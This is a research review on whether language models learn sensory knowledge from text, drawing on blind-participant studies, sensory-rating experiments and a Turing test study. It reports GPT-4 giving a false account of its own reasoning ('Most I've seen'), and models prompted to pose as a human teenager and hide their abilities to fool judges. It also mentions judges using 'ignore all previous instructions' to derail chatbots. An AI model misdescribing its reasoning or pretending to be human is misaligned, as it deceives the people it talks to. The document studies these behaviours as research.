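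Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, argued that Kim and colleagues had dismissed language too quickly. They used simple programs that learn a vector for each word by predicting the words around it and have no mechanism for drawing inferences. The distances between the vectors for animal names correlated with how blind and sighted people had sorted the animals, though the vectors held much less information about colour than about shape. For verbs such as "sparkle", the programs' correlation was 0.63 with blind people's judgements and 0.59 with sighted people's, well below the 0.90 correlation between the two groups.

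In their *Reply to Lewis et al.* (2019), Kim and colleagues said they had never meant to reject language as a source of knowledge. They think language mainly teaches blind people which animals belong together, and that people infer the rest. They also noted that the program made mistakes no person makes, such as attributing feathers to goldfish.

The goldfish example is good evidence that people do something these programs don't. It is weaker evidence about language models, which learn far more from their text, as the names of fathers and mothers showed with Turney's program. Both sides agree that people can learn from language what things look like, but they disagree about how much the listener has to work out.

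### Why a stop sign is red

The same laboratory then studied what blind people understand about colour beyond particular facts. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes the three experiments, in which Judy Kim and colleagues tested 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people.

When the researchers asked for a common colour of a banana, only half the blind participants said yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But the two groups largely agreed about which things vary in colour. Both expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, but not two books.

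Blind and sighted participants made the same distinctions for objects that neither group could have seen. The researchers described a remote island where people used green "Enly" gems for power and yellow "Kanpas" to spray chemicals around the home, and asked how likely another object of the same kind was to be the same colour. Both groups thought a matching colour was more likely for natural objects, and for man-made objects whose colour has a purpose, than for other man-made objects.

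The groups also gave similar explanations. For things like stop signs, about half of each group mentioned convention and about a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) gives the example of a blind participant who thought polar bears were black, and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. (Under the white fur, a polar bear's skin really is black.)

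The blind participants would have seemed ignorant about colour if they had been quizzed on the colours of common objects, but much like everyone else if they had been asked why objects have their colours. Asking why is also a better test of reasoning, because the island's objects were invented and nobody could have remembered the answers.

People can also know a fact about colour without using it. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), most of the blind participants in an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but they didn't use colour to group them. French's rating games are meant to detect this sort of difference between knowing a fact and using it.

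### The colour circle, learned from words

Sighted people's judgements of which colours are alike form a circle, running from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Researchers find this by asking people how similar pairs of colours are, then using a program to map the colours so that similar ones are close together. Marmor (1978) described earlier work in which blind people's colour words fell into just two clusters, one warm and one cool, and results varied a lot between people. Armin Saysani's thesis, *How the Blind "See" Colour*, reports that people born blind produced a roughly circular map, much closer to the sighted one.

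Saysani and colleagues also asked 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people, all speakers of New Zealand English, to rate nine colours on 17 scales such as cold to hot, calm to angry and unripe to ripe. The two groups' average ratings were very similar, although the blind participants agreed less with each other. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that both blind and sighted people think red is heavier than yellow, but blind people think so less strongly.

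Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, tested whether learning that blue is cold depends on sentences such as "his lips were blue with cold". They trained a word-vector program on fiction, and its scores predicted the ratings of both groups in Saysani's study. They then deleted every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the adjectives, about 1 per cent of the text, and retrained the program. It predicted the ratings about as well as before.

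Next they asked 100 sighted students for a word that links each colour with each adjective, such as "ice" for blue and cold, and deleted the sentences containing the common answers. This removed 31 per cent of the text and made the predictions much worse. A different deletion that removed 80 per cent did less damage, so the amount of text lost was probably not the main cause. The program had apparently learned that blue is cold largely from sentences about things that are both. One of the most useful sentences was about the smell of cold seaside air and didn't mention blue.

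A text can teach a colour association that none of its sentences states. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, found that vectors trained on fiction predicted people's colour associations even better than GPT-4 did.

### Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 on the same questions

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, and one object in each pair had a reason to be colourful. For example, a fairy tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with mild painkillers.

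Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects with a reason to be colourful, and by similar amounts. Hauptman and colleagues also compared each participant's estimates with the average of 40 sighted people. The typical correlation was 0.72 for the other sighted participants and 0.59 for the blind ones. Both groups' correlations with GPT-4's estimates were lower, at about 0.5. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 "does not fully capture human performance".

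That comparison is hard on GPT-4. Averaging 40 people irons out their individual oddities, so almost anyone will agree better with the average than with a single person. The researchers also report a measure of agreement within each group, Kendall's *W*, which was 0.54 for the blind participants and 0.57 for the 19 sighted ones. For *m* people, the average correlation between two of them is

(*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

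which gives about 0.51 for two blind people and 0.55 for two sighted people. GPT-4's estimates were therefore about as close to a typical participant's as another participant's would have been.

A finer comparison used how many more colours people gave to one object in a pair than to the other. The correlation was 0.86 between the two sighted samples and 0.51 between blind and sighted people. GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.60 with those of the blind participants but only 0.23 with those of the sighted ones, and the 0.23 could easily be chance. Hauptman and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. It is hard to be sure with only 30 pairs, but the pattern might equally mean that both lack information that language leaves out.

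GPT-4 also made at least one very odd estimate, putting tape for scrapbooking almost five standard deviations above its average for all the objects, whereas sighted people put it slightly below theirs. Its explanations could also be misleading. A blind participant reasoned that an instruction manual would have a single colour, to make it easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4 wrote, "Most I've seen usually have a base color", though it had never seen a manual. A sighted person would explain the answer this way, so the explanation scores well for humanlikeness, but it is a false account of how GPT-4 arrived at its estimate. This version of GPT-4 dates from June 2023, so its odd estimates are a poor guide to current models.

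Blind people also have much that a text-only system lacks. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) mentions touch and hearing, but blind people also have smell, taste, a moving body and a brain that evolved to deal with the physical world. Touch clearly helps, as *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) shows. Blind people asked to act out words in silence used gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up.

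Colour allows the fairest comparison between blind people and text-only systems because touch reveals nothing about it, but a blind person still has an advantage. As Harnad argued, she can build on her other senses, so when she learns that red is hot, she already knows what heat feels like. The system, however, has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime. Because of these differences, blind people's success doesn't show that a machine could learn the same things from text, so we have to test machines directly.

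### A cube, a sphere and a new pair of eyes

Another experiment in Saysani's thesis shows that knowing facts about colour doesn't give people the skill of seeing it. When people who can't tell red from green judged the similarity of coloured cards, the red–green direction disappeared from their map. It returned when the cards had the colours' names printed on them. When the participants judged the names alone, their map didn't differ significantly from that of people with normal colour vision, so a test that used only words would not have detected their colour blindness.

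The classic version of this problem is about shape. William Molyneux, a Dublin lawyer, asked Locke to imagine a man born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* quotes him asking whether the man, on gaining his sight, could tell which was which by looking. Like Mary leaving her black-and-white room, the man would already know a great deal about what he was seeing for the first time.

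Richard Held and colleagues tried to answer the question in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011), a study of patients from Project Prakash, which finds and treats blind children in India. They tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within two days of surgery on the first eye. All five had been blind from birth with cataracts or clouded corneas. The patients felt or saw a simple shape from a children's building set, then had to pick it out from two shapes.

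| Shape first presented by | Choice made by | Average correct (guessing gives 50 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Touch | 98 per cent |
| Sight | Sight | 92 per cent |
| Touch | Sight | 58 per cent |

The patients could tell the shapes apart by touch and by sight, but could barely match a shape they had felt to one they saw. Held and colleagues later retested three of them with new shapes, one after only five days. All three had improved considerably, with no training beyond ordinary life.

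Philosophers disagree about how this experiment bears on Molyneux's question. John Schwenkler argues that the patients may have matched shapes by sight using simple features, such as the number of lines, without yet seeing them as solid objects. If so, they failed to connect felt shapes with seen ones because their vision was immature, and the experiment did not test whether a mind can make that connection immediately. Success would also have been hard to interpret. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* points out that a patient might work out what a shape is, for example by counting its corners, instead of recognising it.

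On either interpretation, the patients already knew the shapes well by touch before the operation and still had to learn to recognise them by sight. A text-only system that could describe a cube perfectly might likewise be unable to find one in a picture if someone connected a camera to it. The system might not learn as quickly as the patients did, because they had brains ready to combine sight and touch and could handle the objects they saw.

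### Intelligence tests without pictures

The Wechsler scales, which are among the most widely used intelligence tests, combine spoken questions with visual tasks. In the spoken parts, people define words, do sums in their heads and explain how two things are alike. In one of the visual parts, they copy a pattern with coloured blocks. An examiner testing a blind person typically gives only the spoken parts.

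Some tests replace the visual tasks with tasks done by touch. The Haptic Intelligence Scale, from the 1960s, has a version of the block task in which the sides of the blocks differ in texture instead of colour.

A text-only system shouldn't be marked down for failing to see the blocks in an intelligence test, any more than a blind person should. But an examiner who leaves out the blocks is relying on the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. A blind woman's vocabulary and mental arithmetic are therefore some evidence of how well she would handle patterns. We can't assume the same of a machine, which might define every word in the dictionary and still be very bad at patterns.

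The spoken parts also measure different things in a machine than in a person. A large vocabulary is impressive in someone who learned it from a few decades of conversation and reading, but much less so in a system trained on trillions of words. Repeating a list of digits tests a person's memory but not a language model's, as Centaur showed.

Replacing the visual parts of a test is therefore a better precedent than dropping them. A tester can describe a block pattern in words or as a grid of letters and ask the system to complete it. This may change how hard the puzzle is, just as feeling a pattern one block at a time strains memory more than seeing it whole. Psychologists can account for this by comparing a blind person's score with those of other blind people. They could likewise compare a text-only system's score with those of sighted people given the same grid of letters.

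## Experiments comparing the sensory judgements of language models and people

Blind people also learn through touch, hearing and movement, so their success with words like "sparkle" doesn't show how much a machine could learn from text alone. Researchers can test this more directly by asking language models and people the same questions about the senses. Turney could check his program only against an informal survey, but researchers can now use sensory norms, which are many people's average ratings of how strongly a word's meaning involves each sense or part of the body.

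For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated nearly 40,000 English words from 0 to 5. According to *Words that make SENSE* (2026), the norms cover six senses: sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, which is the sense of what is happening inside one's body. They also cover actions with five parts of the body: the hand or arm, the foot or leg, the mouth or throat, the torso and the head.

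### How to compare a model's ratings with people's

The simplest comparison takes one sense at a time. Researchers rank the words by how strongly people say they involve smell, say, then rank them by the model's ratings, and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / ( *n*(*n*² − 1) )

Here *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0 and opposite ones give −1. (Some studies correlate the ratings themselves instead of the ranks.)

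A word's meaning usually involves several senses at once, though. A method called representational similarity analysis therefore compares pairs of words. It calculates how far apart each pair is in people's ratings and in the model's, then correlates the two sets of distances. Here is a small example with invented ratings:

| Word | Smell (people) | Hearing (people) | Smell (model) | Hearing (model) |
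|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Bonfire | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Thunder | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The model puts the words in the same order as people do for smell, and again for hearing, so both correlations are 1. The distances between words come out differently:

| Pair | Distance (people) | Rank | Distance (model) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar and bonfire | √(1² + 3²) = 3.2 | 1 | √(2² + 3²) = 3.6 | 2 |
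| Bonfire and thunder | √(4² + 2²) = 4.5 | 2 | √(2² + 1²) = 2.2 | 1 |
| Vinegar and thunder | √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 | 3 | √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 | 3 |

Two of the word pairs have swapped ranks, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5. Because the model underrated the smell of a bonfire, it placed bonfires closer to thunder than to vinegar. Three words are too few to support much of a conclusion, but real studies use hundreds or thousands.

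Both methods measure humanlikeness, because they compare the model's answers with people's. A high correlation means that the model reproduces people's reports. It doesn't mean that the model feels anything, or that it could recognise vinegar by its smell, since a woman born without a sense of smell could also give vinegar a 5.

### Agreement on feelings, senses and movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words. The versions tested date from around 2023, so they are now very old. Besides the Lancaster norms, the study used seven of the nine scales in the Glasgow norms, for which 829 people rated words. These seven scales cover qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is, and none concerns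 a particular sense.

At first the models responded to the Lancaster questions by pointing out that they had no body. The researchers reworded the questions to ask about people's experience instead of the model's own, and the models then answered them. This sensible fix also made the task openly one of mimicry, since the models now had to predict what people would report.

GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand or arm. The decline wasn't perfectly regular, since the correlation was only 0.64 for how exciting a word is. But all four models' ratings matched people's significantly less closely on the Lancaster scales than on the Glasgow ones.

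The similarity analysis compared each model with individual people and gave these average correlations:

| Model | Non-sensory features | Senses | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| PaLM and Gemini | 0.27 to 0.35 | 0.14 or less | 0.14 or less |

By this measure, GPT-4's judgements matched people's as closely for the senses as for everything else except movements, where the match was weaker. The claim in the paper's title, that models don't recover sensory features, fits the two Google models much better than it fits GPT-4.

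A correlation of 0.45 is also better than it looks, because individual people don't agree very closely either. On each scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings agreed with a person's less closely than another person's did. They found no evidence of this for GPT-4 on any of the seven non-sensory scales, on four of the six senses or on two of the five body parts. For sight and touch, GPT-4's ratings agreed with individuals' ratings more closely than those agreed with each other. It did worst on hearing. The other three models' ratings fell short of the agreement between people on every sense and body part.

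The researchers offer two explanations for the trouble with movements. People may write about movements less often, or knowledge of them may depend more on having a body. The first explanation seems likely, at least for the torso. A gardener who writes about digging a trench will mention the spade and the mud, but she has little reason to mention her torso.

### Colours as codes, notes as numbers

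Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic about what text conveys. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, they asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of sensations are. The models received descriptions in text, so a colour appeared as the hex code used on web pages, such as #FF0000 for pure red. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers from the model for each pair.

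| Sensation | Best model's correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
| Spoken consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre of musical instruments | 0.42 |

The researchers collected the pitch and consonant judgements themselves, so they could also measure how well people agree. When they split the participants into two groups, the groups' judgements had a correlation of 0.90 on pitch but only 0.46 on consonants. GPT-4 did about as well as people on both.

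The correlations were highest for sensations that people can describe with numbers. A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, and a model could do well on loudness by subtracting one decibel figure from another. Agreement was lower for sensations that are harder to describe with numbers, such as the sound of an oboe or the taste of quinine.

Subtraction doesn't explain all of the ratings, however. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially alike, even though notes closer together in pitch sound less alike. The models' similarity ratings also rose at exactly 12 semitones, which is an octave. GPT-4 mentioned octaves when justifying its ratings, and it explained its consonant ratings by where in the vocal tract a speaker makes each sound. A system needs the same knowledge to count the tongue's touches when someone says "lemon".

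GPT-4's answers also depended on the language of the question. The researchers had people and models name 330 colours, choosing from 15 colour words. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 made this distinction when asked in Russian. In English, it called 46 of the colours turquoise, while English speakers chose that word for 15. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical naming, GPT-4's agreement with a group of English speakers was 0.59. The same group's agreement with people in an earlier laboratory study was 0.73 to 0.75.

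Before chatbots were in wide use, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested whether text carries the structure of colour. It studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early language models that learned from text alone. The researchers put colour words into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and took the vectors that the models calculated for those words, rather than asking the models questions. They compared the vectors with a map of colours on which distance corresponds to how different two colours look.

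For 18 common colour words, the two arrangements had rank correlations of up to 0.33, which is weak, but the agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. They also fitted a formula that turned vectors into positions on the map. With BERT's vectors, the formula explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than with shuffled colours. The figure was about 71 with simple counts of neighbouring words, much like Turney's, so a program far cruder than a language model could obtain most of this information.

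### Why the two conclusions differ

The optimistic and pessimistic results conflict less than they appear to. Marjieh and colleagues described each sensation to the model and asked it to compare two of them, so the question contained much of the physical information. Xu and colleagues gave the model only a word, such as "flower", and asked how much people experience it by smelling or with the torso. Answering required knowledge of flowers and a guess about how people use the scale.

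The two studies also scored the models differently. Marjieh and colleagues compared them with averages over many people, while Xu and colleagues' similarity analysis compared them with individuals, who are harder to match. Two models that imitate people equally well can therefore have a correlation of 0.9 in one study and 0.45 in the other. Marjieh and colleagues also tested six sensations, but did not test movements of the limbs or torso, where Xu and colleagues found the largest gap.

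The three example ratings may also have helped, because they showed the models how people use the scale. A later experiment suggests that this information matters a great deal.

### Teaching a model to use the scale

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, by training it further on the Lancaster ratings for 2,358 words. They then tested it on 1,572 other words.

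In the similarity analysis, the model's correlation with people rose from 0.19 before this training to 0.72 after it. The model had initially rated "shouter" about the same for most senses and body parts, but after training it rated the word clearly higher for hearing and the mouth, as people do.

The examples gave the model no new senses and didn't mention the test words, so it must already have learned from text most of what it needed to know about those words. From the ratings, it learned to express this knowledge in numbers similar to those people give. Its original score of 0.19 was therefore a poor measure of what it had failed to learn from text.

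Training on Dutch words raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. Even the correlation for movements rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. But training on multiple-choice questions about perception hardly improved the ratings. The researchers see this as a sign that the form of the task matters, and that exposure to human judgements isn't enough.

A study of Chinese supports the view that much of the information is in the text. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, gathered ratings from 378 native speakers of Mandarin on the same six senses and five body parts. For each sense and body part, they fitted a simple formula to predict the ratings from word vectors that an older kind of program had learned from Chinese web pages and news. They tested each formula only on words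 they hadn't used to fit it.

The predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with people's ratings. Among the senses and body parts rated, the correlation was highest for sight (0.78) and lowest for taste (0.39). The similarity analysis covered all of the roughly four million pairs of 2,859 words and gave 0.54.

The formula, working from text alone, agreed with the raters about as well as another group of people did. Its average correlation with their ratings was 0.62. When the researchers compared those ratings with an earlier set of Chinese norms for 664 nouns, the average correlation was also 0.62. The comparison isn't quite even, because the formula had learned from the same raters' scores for other words and the two figures cover different words.

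The figure for taste is low partly because more than 80 per cent of the words had an average taste rating below 1, which left few real differences to predict. For words that people did associate with taste, the formula's predictions were too low. People rated "breakfast" 4.5 for taste and 3.9 for smell, while the formula predicted 3.0 and 2.3.

### Has the model already read the answers?

The Lancaster norms are freely available online, so a language model's training data may include them. If the model recalled the ratings, a high correlation between its answers and the norms would show little more than memorization.

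Xu and colleagues checked their results against other published ratings. GPT-4's correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.88 for pleasantness and from 0.64 to 0.43 for how exciting a word is. This shows that the main result didn't depend entirely on one set of ratings, but it can't rule out memorisation, because the other ratings were also public.

The models' failures are better evidence about whether they memorised the Lancaster norms. The table lists a word's torso rating beside its touch rating, so a model that had memorised it should be equally good at both. GPT-4o-mini came out about four years after the norms. Before Wu and colleagues trained it, its sight ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so it wasn't reciting the table, even if the table was in its training data.

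The best protection against a model having already seen the test data is to collect new data. Marjieh and colleagues collected judgements of pitch and consonants that were not in the models' training text, and GPT-4 matched people on both. Chen and colleagues instead used simple word vectors, partly because a large model might have seen the test data or learned from images.

### Four things that come to mind

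In all these experiments, the tester names the sense and the model gives a number. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also ran a test that named no sense. They asked 21 models for four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, a task psychologists had earlier given to people.

They then sorted the answers into four categories. For "sympathy", "hug" counts as something people sense or do, "friends" as social, "joy" as an inner state and "sun" as a mere verbal association. For each noun, they calculated the share of answers in each category and correlated these shares with those from people's answers.

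| | Inner states and emotions | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5 per cent | 26.0 per cent | 0.97 (between groups, estimated) |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5 per cent | 44.7 per cent | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5 per cent | 48.1 per cent | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6 per cent | 47.9 per cent | 0.26 |

The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 0.38, and bigger or newer models did no better. The models resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Newer models have since replaced the three in the table too.

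In the first experiment, people answered about German words, while the models saw English translations. A second experiment avoided this mismatch by using an English-language study with 235 abstract words, and it gave almost the same result. The best model reached a correlation of 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people. The models' correlations were higher on concrete words, at 0.36 to 0.53.

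The share of the models' answers about things people can sense or do was close to the human share, although the models often gave these answers for different words than people did. They mainly left out how people feel inside.

When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models for ratings, the gap shrank. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as whether the word relates to colour, sound or emotion. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. On the five sensory scales, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. The models were still weak on the one scale about movement, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 0.12.

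The models evidently encode a good deal about how words relate to the senses and emotions, but they don't use it unprompted as people do. This matters for French's argument because his rating games name what the player should judge, such as the smell of a wet bath towel, and so resemble the task that models are good at. An open question like "What does mercy make you think of?" might distinguish a machine from a person more easily.

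The wording of the instructions explains a small part of the gap between models and people. When the researchers asked for the first things "an ordinary person" would associate with the word, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0.27 to 0.34 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.26 to 0.30, while GPT-5.4 barely changed. Asking the models to recall moments when they had personally experienced what the word refers to made all three models' answers less like people's.

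The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot may also explain some of the difference from people. With the same prompt, a version of Qwen3-8B trained only to predict text scored 0.45, while the chatbot version scored 0.36. For Gemma-3-4B, the scores were 0.41 and 0.37. Such a drop would be expected if developers reward useful answers over typical ones. But the comparison covers only two small models, and both text predictors still gave far more verbal associations than people do.

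### Does training on images help?

If models give worse ratings because they lack senses, adding a sense should improve those ratings. Xu and colleagues tested this prediction by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. The newer model in each pair had trained on images as well as text.

For each of the 18 scales, the researchers measured how closely people's ratings tracked their ratings for sight. Imageability tracks sight closely, for example, while taste hardly does. The newer models improved most on the scales that track sight. How closely a scale tracks sight accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 per cent from PaLM to Gemini.

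A general improvement in the model would have improved the results on all the scales together, so the pattern is some evidence that images helped. But the newer models also differed in size and training text, and better text could have helped most with the same scales. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek trained that model on text, so images can't be the only way to reach GPT-4's level.

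Other comparisons suggest that training on images helps less. Marjieh and colleagues reasoned that if pictures had helped GPT-4, it should have improved most on colour. Its correlation was higher than the average of the two older models by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste, and photographs could not have helped with pitch or taste. They attributed the improvement to richer text. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, which was also trained on more than text, spread its ratings more evenly across the senses but didn't match people's ratings any better.

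*The Grounding Gap* has the most closely matched comparison of models, between two sizes of Qwen3 and the corresponding versions that can process images. The text-only model gave more humanlike ratings at both sizes (0.70 against 0.52 for the larger pair, and 0.51 against 0.46 for the smaller). The versions may differ in other parts of their training, so this doesn't prove that images do harm, but it is hard to reconcile with a large benefit.

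Researchers have also compared models with activity in people's brains, and those results are mixed too. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) cites one comparison, based on brain responses to single words, that favoured models trained on images. Another, which focused on what words convey about experience, favoured text-only models. The new study uses matched pairs of models and gives both only text, so that the effect of a picture in the input can't be mistaken for a lasting effect of training on pictures.

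Pictures may be the wrong way to close the largest remaining gap. A photograph of someone digging a trench shows the spade, the mud and the bent back, but not which muscles ache the next morning. People may be remembering that ache when they rate how much digging involves the torso.

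## Turing tests with human judges

A researcher who asks a language model how strongly vinegar smells can compare its answer with those of thousands of people. The judge in a Turing test has no such data and must decide which of two strangers on a screen is human based on a few minutes of conversation and her own idea of how people talk.

### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2025) reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges could no longer pick out the person in the three-player game. They published the study in *PNAS*, with a longer experiment added, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

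The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes to decide which was which. Each message could contain at most 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so that they didn't arrive impossibly fast. Each conversation typically had eight messages, about four of them from the judge.

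Over 1,023 games, this is how often judges chose the machine as the human:

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt | 69 per cent | 76 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona prompt | 45 per cent | 65 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 without one | 26 per cent | 47 per cent | 38 per cent |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28 per cent | 42 per cent | 36 per cent |
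| ELIZA | 18 per cent | 27 per cent | 23 per cent |
| GPT-4o without a persona prompt | 17 per cent | 25 per cent | 21 per cent |

Judges who couldn't tell the players apart would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 much more often than that when it had a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person. The judges therefore weren't just guessing, and something about the model's messages seemed more human to them than what the actual human wrote.

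Llama's result matters more for the question of the senses. The version that played, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, is a text-only model, whereas GPT-4.5 can also take in images. Llama still held its own against people who had eyes, ears and lunch plans. (The students may have had a slight edge over it. Its 49 wins in 108 games against them fit pure guessing, but they also fit judges who were right a little more often than not.)

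ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was included to check that the judges were paying attention, and mostly they were. Some of those who judged ELIZA to be the human said it was too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, but it was tested only without a persona, so its score of 21 per cent is a poor guide to how well it could have imitated a person.

### A 19-year-old who doesn't know much

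The no-persona prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the model recent news and the rules of the game. The persona version also told the model to act as an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang, replies in very few words and has a limited knowledge of the world. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best.

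The persona mainly hides the model's abilities. A model that can explain the causes of the Thirty Years' War has to act as if it can't, much as Turing expected his machine to get some sums wrong on purpose. Hiding ability was sensible, because judges who said a player lacked knowledge that an AI would have were among the most likely to reach a correct verdict.

The character also helps hide a player's lack of senses. If a judge asks about the smell of rain, the player can reply "idk, nice i guess". A bored teenager might well type that, and it contains nothing that could be wrong. An eager, detailed answer would give the judge far more to check.

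The use of personas in Turing tests predates language models. In 2014, the organizers of a competition at the University of Reading announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Its developers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its English and its ignorance. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) noted that Goostman had much in common with a persona that Jones and Bergen had used in an earlier study.

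The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent without changing its abilities, so the win rate is not a good measure of ability. Bergen drew a similar conclusion in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." He explains that the models won by making the mistakes a human would make, not by showing how much they knew.

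Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone can't explain why the models passed. They reason that because each game compares a machine directly with a person, the machine must seem more human than half of the people it meets, and such tricks can only keep it from failing for superficial reasons. This is right about long conversations, but in a game of four questions both players may answer every question well, and the judge may then decide based on slang and a missing full stop. Language style was the most common kind of reason judges gave, at 27 per cent.

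The human players also had no coaching. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they, too, had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

### What the judges asked

Judges spent much of their time on small talk. Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions into types, and a single game could count under more than one type.

| What the judge did | Share of games |
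|---|---|
| Made small talk about the player's day, job or other personal details | 61 per cent |
| Asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences | 50 per cent |
| Asked whether the player was human | 19 per cent |
| Asked about the player's surroundings, such as the weather or the game's screen | 13 per cent |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning | 12 per cent |

The second row includes questions about bodily sensation, such as "what does warmth feel like?", the preprint's example of a question about human experience. The row also includes all requests for jokes or opinions on pineapple pizza, so questions about sensation must have come up in well under half of the games.

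In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges who asked about human experiences or the weather were among the least accurate. The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as a burst of random letters, or tried a standard trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the player to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did either, and Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

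They attribute the failure of the experience questions to the training text, which contains a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. This is plausible, but a judge who asks what warmth feels like also doesn't know what a person will say. People describe warmth in so many ways that nearly any answer could be human. Similarly, if one player reports drizzle and the other sunshine, the judge learns nothing unless she knows where at least one of them is sitting.

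The students could ask about things they had in common, such as the latest slang or where to get lunch on campus, and they were more accurate than the Prolific participants against every machine in the study. They still chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over their fellow students more than two-thirds of the time. Neither knowing about language models nor frequently using chatbots reliably improved accuracy.

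### More time

A conversation longer than five minutes might have exposed the models, so Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games with 205 new Prolific participants, each game lasting the full 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

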